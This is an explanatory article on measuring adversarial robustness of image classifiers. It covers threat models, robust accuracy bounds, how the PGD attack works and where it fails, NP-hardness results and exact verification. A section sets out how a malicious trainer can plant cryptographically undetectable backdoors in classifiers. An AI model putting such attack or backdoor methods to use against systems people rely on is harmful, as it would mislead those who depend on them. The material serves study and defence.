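# Heuristics in adversarial attacks and the difficulty of measuring robustness

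## Robust accuracy and why an attack bounds it only from above

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Interest in it grew quickly after 2013, when research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy showed that very slight changes to their inputs could make trained models err. Researchers usually measure robustness by attacking a model and counting the inputs on which it fails. The attacks are search procedures with no guarantee of success, so a poor search makes a model look more robust than it is. Researchers have since studied how large that error can get and how a tester might notice it.

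### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used in much of this research, has ten labels (aeroplane, frog, truck and so on). Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, which are the red, green and blue brightness values of its 32 × 32 pixels, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each label, and predicts the label with the highest logit. A further formula turns the logits into probabilities without changing which label scores highest.

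Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. Each step uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input's brightness values, and nudges each value in the direction that raises the loss. If the predicted label becomes wrong and the changes stay within set limits, the result is an adversarial example.

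In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can be enough for an attack. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker can change each of n values by at most ε, moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of values, even though no single change gets larger. For 3,072 values, weights of size 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the total by about 0.09. This difference explains why a model can withstand noise almost perfectly and still fail against an attacker.

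Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues found them close enough to linear for a single step along the sign of the gradient to work as an attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one such step with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence because nobody can test the claim without it. An attacker with no limits can always win, for instance by replacing the picture of a frog with a picture of a truck.

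The attacker's goal is usually any wrong label at all (an untargeted attack), sometimes one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). As for what the attacker may change, most work on images sets a perturbation budget ε and one of two ways to measure the change δ:

- The l-infinity limit caps the largest single change: no brightness value may move by more than ε.
- The l2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the two images: the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε.

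A robustness figure measured under an l2 limit cannot be compared with one measured under an l-infinity limit, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids. An l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one brightness value by half its range, which an l-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. The l-infinity budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives an l2 distance of about 1.7 and exceeds the l2 budget.

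Computers typically store pictures with 256 brightness levels per colour, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses that budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 0.5 for the l2 track. The field chose budgets like these so that no allowed change would alter an image's true label. An l-infinity budget of 0.5 is too large for this, as Carlini and colleagues point out, because the attacker can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess.

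Real attackers are not bound by such limits and can rotate a picture, crop it or stick something on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-based threat model is highly limited but defend it as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails even here will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing this test does not show that a model would withstand realistic attacks.

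The rest of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the top label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might try to keep secret: the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, random numbers drawn at test time, and query access. They hold that a compelling threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. They also argue that a defence is not more robust merely because attacking it takes longer, such as ten seconds instead of one.

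An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use, since existing attacks and their default settings were developed against older defences. The typical pitfall is gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. For example, a model might first round its inputs to a few coarse levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows gradients has no direction to go in.

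Adversarial training tries to remove a model's adversarial examples by training it on new ones generated throughout training. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment, it cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. For n test inputs x with true labels y, a classifier c and a set Δ of allowed changes,

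robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of 1[c(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum is over all allowed changes δ, so an input scores 0 if any of them makes the prediction wrong. The sum then averages these scores over the inputs. Making no change is also allowed, so an image the model already gets wrong scores 0, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

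The minimum is hard to compute. A few hundred random changes are enough to estimate an average, but they can easily miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Checking every point is also impossible in practice, since even at whole brightness levels each of 3,072 values has up to 17 allowed settings. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

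Testers therefore search for one harmful δ per image, using an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed region. If the attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can verify it by feeding it to the model, confirming the wrong label and checking that the change is within budget. A failed search doesn't prove that the image is robust, because a longer or better search might have succeeded. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that PGD needed a median of three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet model, but some images take thousands of steps before the label changes, so a tester who stops at a hundred will record those images as robust.

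The images that an attack breaks are always a subset of the images that can be broken, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A stronger attack brings this bound closer to the true value, but no attack can push it below that value. This assumes a model that gives the same answer every time, and the definition needs adjusting for a model with random components. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender claims that no attack works, and a list of failed attacks only partly supports that claim.

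A bound from the other side needs a proof. Verification methods try to show mathematically that no allowed change alters the label of a given image, and the share of test images with such a proof is the verified accuracy. Hence

verified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The lower bound is also inexact, because a verifier that uses loose approximations will fail to certify some safe images. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that verified accuracy depends on the tightness of the verifier as well as on the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) examined small MNIST networks and found that the best approximate methods certified less than half of the true safe distance.

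The gap between the two bounds varies widely. For one MNIST model trained with certification in mind, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured 93.96% accuracy under attack, only 0.64 percentage points above the verified 93.32%. For another MNIST model, at a smaller perturbation budget, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues ran out of time on many images, so the robust accuracy is known only to lie between 69.2% and 85.6%.

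Most published robust accuracy figures, including those for the current leading models, are upper bounds with no lower bound beside them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 186 RobustBench models and lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation size of 8/255 with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. The model's true robust accuracy on this test set is therefore at most 75.28%.

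### Several attacks on the same images

Any successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, so the right way to combine attacks is to count an image as a failure if at least one of them succeeds on it. Averaging the attacks' scores makes no sense for a worst-case quantity, and reporting only the best single attack omits failures that only the others found.

Combining several attacks often lowers measured robust accuracy only slightly below what the best single attack gives. On one well-known CIFAR-10 model, accuracy was 59.54% under the best attack in AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four, and 59.53% under all four. The four attacks differed much more on a defence by Xiao and colleagues. One broke no image and left accuracy at the clean 79.28%, two others lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, a black-box attack lowered it to 20.44%, and all four together lowered it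 to 18.50%. The defence's original paper had reported 52.4%. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) also reports upper bounds from two attacks that differ by over 22 percentage points on a single MNIST model.

The same logic applies to the early result for adversarial training, an error of 17.9% on examples that Goodfellow and colleagues built with the trained model's own gradients. Examples built on the original, undefended network produced an error of 19.6% on the trained model. The direct attack, despite full access to its target, therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 1.7% of the images.

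### A worked example

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of the 900 and attack B breaks 280. Together they break 350 different images, so both succeed on 230. A verifier proves 480 images safe.

| Status of the image | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 100 |
| Both attacks succeed | 230 |
| Only A succeeds | 70 |
| Only B succeeds | 50 |
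| Verifier proves it safe | 480 |
| Unknown | 70 |

A tester who runs only A reports a robust accuracy of 60%, one who runs only B reports 62%, and one who runs both reports 55%. All three are valid upper bounds, and the lowest is the most informative. The true robust accuracy on these images is between 48% and 55%, depending on how many of the 70 images that nobody has broken or proved safe can be broken. Without the verifier, the tester would know only that it is at most 55%.

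### Sampling error

The interval from 48% to 55% applies only to these 1,000 images. People usually want to know how the model does on images of this kind in general, and a different sample of 1,000 would give somewhat different counts. For a share p measured on n independent images, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.1 percentage points either way for p = 0.55 and n = 1,000. The lower bound from the proofs needs the same margin, because each certificate covers only one image and its surroundings. Allowing for sampling error at both ends widens the range to roughly 45–58%.

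Testing more images reduces sampling error, but correcting the error from a weak attack takes a stronger attack. With 10,000 images the margin shrinks to about one point, but attack A alone will still give a figure near 60%. A perfect attack on 1,000 images would remove the error from the weak attack but leave the three-point margin unchanged. Sampling error can also make the estimate too high or too low, whereas a weak attack always leads to an overestimate of the model's robust accuracy.

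The margin matters most for large models, where attacks take more compute and testers use fewer images. Croce and Hein used 1,000 images for ImageNet and measured 27.6% on one model, with a margin of about 2.8 points. The margin does not apply to a comparison of two attacks on the same images, because the difference can be counted directly. In the worked example, the drop from 60% to 55% consists of 50 identifiable images that B broke and A did not.

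## How the PGD attack works and what its user must choose

Robust accuracy depends only on whether the predicted labels are correct. A tiny change to a pixel almost never flips a label, so the gradient of robust accuracy is zero nearly everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. Attacks therefore maximise a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the logits that tends to be high where the model errs. PGD does this in many small steps and was developed from a simpler attack that takes only one.

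### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues named their one-step attack the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where L is the surrogate loss, y is the true label, and the sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. The formula treats the loss as linear around x and makes the move that is best for a linear function under an l-infinity limit. FGSM is therefore exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two labels. On one such model, which told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

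In a deep network the slope changes during the step, so the direction measured at the original image can be wrong by the time the step ends. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) instead took small steps and measured the gradient again after each one. Their "basic iterative method" starts at the unaltered image, moves every value by one brightness level per step, and clips any value that leaves the budget back to the nearest allowed value. For a budget of eight levels it takes ten steps. They chose this number "heuristically" to let the image reach the edge of the allowed region while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

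Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified the procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from random points. (The attack actually climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.) Its update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. A full attack on one image goes as follows:

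1. Choose a starting point x₀, either the image itself or a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project. Under an l-infinity limit this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Under an l2 limit it means shrinking a change that is too long until its length is ε.
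5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from another random point, and count the image as a failure of the model if any run produced a wrong label.

### A two-pixel image

Take an invented image with two pixels, at brightness levels 100 and 150, and an invented model with two labels, A and B. The true label is A, the budget is eight levels, and the step size is three. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and let the logit of B minus the logit of A be

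m(a, b) = ((a − 2)(b + 6) − 38) / 50

The model errs once m is above zero, so PGD can use m as its loss. The gradient is (b + 6)/50 for the first pixel and (a − 2)/50 for the second. Starting from the unaltered image, PGD proceeds like this:

| Step | Pixels | Change (a, b) | m | Gradient | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 150 | 0, 0 | −1.00 | 0.12, −0.04 | +3, −3 |
| 1 | 103, 147 | 3, −3 | −0.70 | 0.06, 0.02 | +3, +3 |
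| 2 | 106, 150 | 6, 0 | −0.28 | 0.12, 0.08 | +3, +3 |
| 3 | 108, 153 | 8, 3 | 0.32 | | none, the label is now B |

In the last move the first pixel would have gone to 109, and the projection brought it back to 108. FGSM fails on this image. It uses only the gradient in the first row, changes the pixels by (8, −8) in a single step, and ends with m = −1.00, no better than where it started. The slope for the second pixel turns positive once the first pixel has risen by more than two levels, but FGSM doesn't recompute the gradient along the way.

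PGD can fail here too. From a starting change of (−6, −7), both gradients are negative and the search moves to the corner (−8, −8), where m is −0.36 and the model still outputs A. Every allowed point nearby has a lower m, so the search stays at this local maximum.

A start at (4, −7) fails for a different reason. The search moves to (1, −4), then back to (4, −7), and alternates between the two forever. With steps of one level instead of three, PGD finds an adversarial example from the same start after eight steps. *WITCHcraft* (2019) describes this kind of oscillation in real attacks and tries to prevent it by giving each pixel a random step size in each iteration.

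With the three-level step, about two thirds of the 289 possible whole-level starts lead to an adversarial example.

### Cross-entropy and margin loss

The cross-entropy loss, on which most classifiers train, is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that the model gives to the right label. In terms of the logits z,

cross-entropy = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives and preferred one based on the difference between two logits. Its untargeted form is the margin loss:

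margin loss = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

The quantity m in the two-pixel example is a margin loss, which is positive exactly when some wrong label has the highest logit. So if an image has an adversarial example, the maximum of the margin loss over the allowed region is positive.

Cross-entropy does not have this property. Suppose one allowed change gives the right label a probability of 0.40 and two wrong labels 0.30 each. The model is still correct, and the loss is 0.92. Another allowed change gives the right label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so the model is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would end at the first change and report the image as robust, unless it had tried the second on the way.

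Very confident models cause a further difficulty. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

If p_y is almost 1, every weight in this sum is almost 0, and rounding can make the gradient exactly 0. A sign step ignores the gradient's size, so a small gradient does no harm, but a zero gradient gives the step no direction. Multiplying all logits by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein designed a variant of the margin loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), in which such a constant cancels out.

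Carlini and Wagner ranked cross-entropy last of their seven objectives, but that ranking doesn't carry over directly to PGD. Their attack minimised the size of the change and the loss together, and they traced the poor results to the difficulty of weighting one against the other. PGD has a fixed budget for the size of the change, so it needs no such weighting. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found cross-entropy and the margin loss about equally good on most models. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was more reliable on average than cross-entropy but did worse on some models, and recommends switching between losses within a run.

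### The other settings

Besides the loss, the user of PGD chooses the step size, the number of steps, the rule that turns a gradient into a step, the starting point, the number of restarts, and whether to aim for a particular wrong label. No theory gives the best values for a given network.

The step size and the number of steps determine how far the search can move. For MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 and ran either 40 or 100 of them. Forty steps can take a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed region, but a pixel that starts at one edge needs 60 to reach the other. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they used steps of 2/255, running seven in training and 20 in their hardest test. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses two steps of 4/255 or ten steps of 2/255.

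Large steps cover the region quickly but can jump over a maximum of the loss or cycle around it. With small steps, the attack may run out of iterations before it reaches a maximum. Adding iterations doesn't fix a poor step size, because the loss usually levels off after a few of them. Croce and Hein therefore consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls.

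The sign rule fits the l-infinity limit because it raises the loss most steeply when every value may move equally far. It also makes the step size easier to choose, which is why Mądry and colleagues say they use it. However, it moves a pixel with almost no influence on the loss as far as the most influential one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, object that this discards information and report that their version with raw gradients outperforms PGD in various settings without extra computation. Gowal and colleagues mostly prefer Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each value to its recent gradients. They found it less sensitive to the step size, although the sign rule was more efficient on some models.

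Starting from the unaltered image makes a run easy to reproduce, but without any randomness a second run would only repeat the first. Random starts make each run different.

An untargeted attack on the margin loss pushes towards whichever wrong label currently has the highest logit, even if no perturbation within the budget can make the model predict that label. A targeted attack replaces the maximum in the margin loss with the logit of one chosen label. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the model gave the lowest probability, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with its many labels, can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Running a targeted attack for each wrong label covers every possible target but takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

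A popular combination is the sign rule with cross-entropy and a fixed step of about ε/10. Gowal and colleagues found it suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. They usually start with Adam, the margin loss and a step size of 0.1 that falls tenfold halfway through the attack and again three quarters of the way through, but they stress that these values also need tuning for each case.

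### What restarts can and cannot do

Restarts are an old remedy for searches that get stuck at a local optimum. Carlini and Wagner already ran their attack from several random points for this reason. If a share p of all starting points leads to an adversarial example, R independent restarts find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R

If each restart independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, at least one success has a probability of 9.6% in ten restarts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. If p is zero, every restart fails, even when adversarial examples exist that PGD cannot reach. The tester doesn't know p, and a hundred failures in a row are strong evidence only against values above about 3%.

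Gowal and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that p can be small even for a simple model. A linear classifier has three labels, and within the allowed range only label 2's logit can exceed the true label's, at the left edge. Towards the right edge, label 1's logit is higher than label 2's and gets closer to the true label's without reaching it. A search on the margin loss that starts in the right half therefore moves to the right edge and fails. With two random starts, the attack succeeds with probability 75%. Running a targeted attack for each of the two wrong labels always succeeds, because the difference between two linear logits has no misleading local maximum.

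They repeated the exercise with a million random linear classifiers with three labels. Ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39% of those where an allowed perturbation could produce only one of the two wrong labels.

The chance p that a single restart succeeds varies across the images in a test set, and the first few restarts break the easy ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images can be broken from half of all starts, and another 100 from one start in a thousand. Ten restarts break about 101 images, and a hundred restarts break about 110. A tester who saw accuracy change so little might conclude that the search had finished, even though about 90 breakable images were still counted as robust.

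Something like this seems to happen in practice. On four CIFAR-10 models, Gowal and colleagues found that extra restarts of ordinary PGD stopped helping. Their own attack, which targets the wrong labels one at a time, broke additional images with the same amount of computation. With a single restart, it did better than ordinary PGD with hundreds.

One reason is that different random starting points can produce similar logits. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew random starts for a robust CIFAR-10 model and found that the average distance between two sets of logits was only 0.38. They then used two gradient steps to push each start towards a random combination of logits, which raised the distance to 6.41. With 20 restarts and equal computation, this lowered accuracy under PGD from 46.06% to 44.45%. On an MNIST model the gain was only 0.1 percentage points.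 *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) attributes part of the problem to the updates, since PGD-type searches tend to move towards the same local optimum.

The user's choices may affect comparisons between models less than they affect each model's measured robustness. When *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD tests with three random starts per image, attacks succeeded more often on both network types it compared, but the networks' relative behaviour stayed the same.

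### The case for PGD as the strongest gradient attack

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They call such an attack a first-order adversary, because the gradient is the first derivative of the loss. If they are right, a model trained to withstand PGD should also withstand all other first-order attacks.

Their evidence comes from an experiment on the shape of the loss, in which they ran PGD from random points around MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the cross-entropy loss. In sets of 20 runs around the same image, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. For five examples, they started PGD from 100,000 random points each and continued every run until the loss stopped rising. The final values lay close together, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

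The end points of the runs were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region would be, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one end point to another. So the region contained many separate local maxima with similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attack using only gradients of the loss would not find significantly better maxima.

For the networks they examined, this is good evidence that the result of a PGD run depends little on luck, and it makes it plausible that another gradient method starting from random points would reach similar values. Later results on two adversarially trained models from the group's public challenge are roughly consistent with this. Under PGD, the MNIST model had 89.62% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 model had 45.21%. Gowal and colleagues lowered these figures to 88.21% and 44.03% with better-tuned attacks that also relied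 only on gradients.

But clustered losses do not show that the search reached the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher values could exist. A hundred thousand random starts will probably find any maximum that the search reaches from more than about 0.003% of starting points, but in a space of 3,072 dimensions, that share can easily be smaller. Suppose a search reaches a much higher maximum only if 20 particular brightness values all start in the upper half of their range. About one random start in a million meets this condition, so 100,000 starts would have a 91% chance of missing the maximum.

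All the runs also used the same search rule and the same loss, so they could all fail in the same way. On a model that masks its gradients, PGD would hardly move from any starting point, and the final losses would cluster tightly because every run had failed. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise well above its starting value, which rules out this failure only for the networks they examined.

Finally, a model can label one input correctly and another incorrectly even when their losses are similar. Robust accuracy depends on whether the model mislabels the highest-loss input the attack finds, so finding a slightly higher loss can be enough to cause an error. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps and 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.

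## What theory and exact verification show about missed adversarial examples

If the loss were concave in the input, every local maximum would also be a global one, and a gradient search with suitable step sizes would reach it from any start, but a neural network's loss isn't concave. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The logits are linear functions of the input as long as each ReLU's input stays on the same side of zero, and their slope changes where a ReLU switches on or off. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, each with its own linear piece.

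Within one linear piece of the network, finding the input that most favours a given wrong label is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But there can be too many pieces to check one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined networks with 300 ReLUs from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each ReLU can be on or off, so such a network can have up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

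### Why no fast attack can always succeed

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Checking a proposed input takes only one run of the network, but finding one is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists believe that a fast general method for such problems exists.

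The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause true, where a clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". For example:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or not c)

Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". For a clause with the terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

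y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all are 0. The output is the sum of these clause values, and it equals the number of clauses exactly when the input solves the puzzle.

The construction also has to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The expression Katz and colleagues give for this does not exclude x = 0.5, but the proof is easy to repair by using max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x) instead. For x from 0 to 1, this sum equals 1 only when x is 0 or 1.

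With this repair, the puzzle can also be posed as a search for an adversarial example. Suppose an image has three values, a, b and c, all equal to 0.5, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.5, so each can be anything from 0 to 1. Label B's logit is the sum of the two clause values and the three repair terms, which is at most 5, and label A's logit is always 4.75. On the original image, B's logit is 2, so the model outputs A. B's logit can exceed 4.75 only if a, b and c are each close to 0 or 1 and rounding them to those numbers solves the puzzle.

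Six of the eight corners do, but a gradient attack can miss them. At (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), raising any value adds 2 per unit to B's logit through the repair term and subtracts only 1 through the second clause, so the search moves to (1, 1, 1). B's logit is 4 there and lower at every nearby point, so the search stops with label A. A puzzle with 30 variables has about a billion corners and may have only one solution.

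The theorem therefore implies that any fast attack almost certainly misses adversarial examples in some networks. It gives no estimate of how often this happens in trained networks, because the proof uses hand-constructed networks and training may never produce anything like them. Katz and colleagues could still prove several properties of their 300-ReLU networks, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

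### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Cryptography can be used to make networks on which all efficient attacks fail. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

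One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check it with a public key. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever output the company wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Anyone who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. This holds even for an attacker who can read all the weights, although they might notice that the network contains a signature check.

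Another construction hides even the presence of the backdoor from someone with full access. It covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The company draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern and runs the rest of the training honestly. For networks with cosine units, distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems, whose difficulty is the basis for much quantum-resistant cryptography. A similar result for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to solve sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

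Suppose that some training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, and that the company planted an undetectable backdoor in one of them. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, but no efficient attack could find one, because finding it would expose the backdoor. An efficient verifier that never issues a false proof could not certify the backdoored classifier, and because it can't distinguish the two, it could not certify the unmodified one either. For both classifiers, accuracy under attack would equal clean accuracy, and verified accuracy would be about zero. The true robust accuracy would match the first figure for the unmodified classifier and the second for the backdoored one.

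These results depend on a malicious trainer, and the argument about robustness also depends on an ideal training method that nobody has. The guarantee against testers with full access doesn't extend to training all layers by gradient descent, as is usually done, and Goldwasser and colleagues call that construction a proof of concept. A network can pass every efficient test and still have adversarial examples everywhere, but these results aren't evidence that ordinary training produces such networks by accident.

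A client can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues average the classifier's outputs over random noise added to the input, so nearby inputs get similar outputs. The defense works only against input changes much smaller than the noise, and adding more noise reduces accuracy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a follow-up by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) on removing backdoors without detecting them.

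### How exact verification works

The cryptographic guarantees hold only against tests that run in a reasonable time. A complete verifier accepts that some cases may take exponentially long, and given enough time it returns either an adversarial example or a proof of safety for every image. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues translates the question into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

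1. For every ReLU, compute bounds l and u on its input z that hold for all allowed changes to the image.
2. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on, so replace it with y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off, so replace it with y = 0.
3. For each remaining, "unstable" ReLU, add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − a) and y ≤ u·a. Together they force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0.
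4. Add the limits on the perturbation and the condition that a wrong label's logit exceeds the right one's.
5. Pass everything to a solver. Any solution is an adversarial example, and if the solver shows that there is none, the image is safe.

Solvers handle the 0-or-1 variables with branch-and-bound, which bounds the result over a region, splits the region if the bound is too weak, and repeats on the pieces. For example, an invented network has one input t, which an attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and two ReLUs, r₁ = max(0, t) and r₂ = max(0, −t). The correct class's logit minus the wrong class's is 1.2 − r₁ − r₂, so the image is safe if this difference is always positive.

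Each ReLU outputs at most 1, so a quick lower bound on the difference is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. This doesn't prove the image safe, because the bound assumes r₁ = r₂ = 1, which no single t can produce. The verifier therefore splits on the first ReLU. If t is at least 0, r₂ is 0, and if t is at most 0, r₁ is 0. The difference is at least 0.2 in both cases, so the image is safe. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.2, the bound in each case would be −0.1, and running the network at t = 1 would confirm an adversarial example.

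In a larger network, undecided parts need further splits, and each split can double the remaining work. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex the same way, since Reluplex also splits a problem into one new problem for each state of a ReLU.

A faster kind of verifier skips the splitting but leaves some images undecided. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) replaces each ReLU with a looser linear description. This gives a region containing every combination of logits the attacker can produce and some the attacker can't. If no point in the region changes the label, the image is safe. If some point does, the image stays undecided, because that point may be impossible to reach, like r₁ = r₂ = 1 in the example.

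Branch-and-bound can also guide an attack. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) looks for adversarial examples by running the real network on the inputs at which its approximation reaches the lowest bound. These inputs can lie in parts of the allowed region that gradient steps from a random start would never reach. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) cites a framework by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) that uses branch-and-bound to build stronger attacks on ReLU networks. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) also optimise directly over the linear pieces of these networks. They expect this to make their attack less susceptible to defences that only disrupt a network's functional properties.

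### Attacks compared with exact answers

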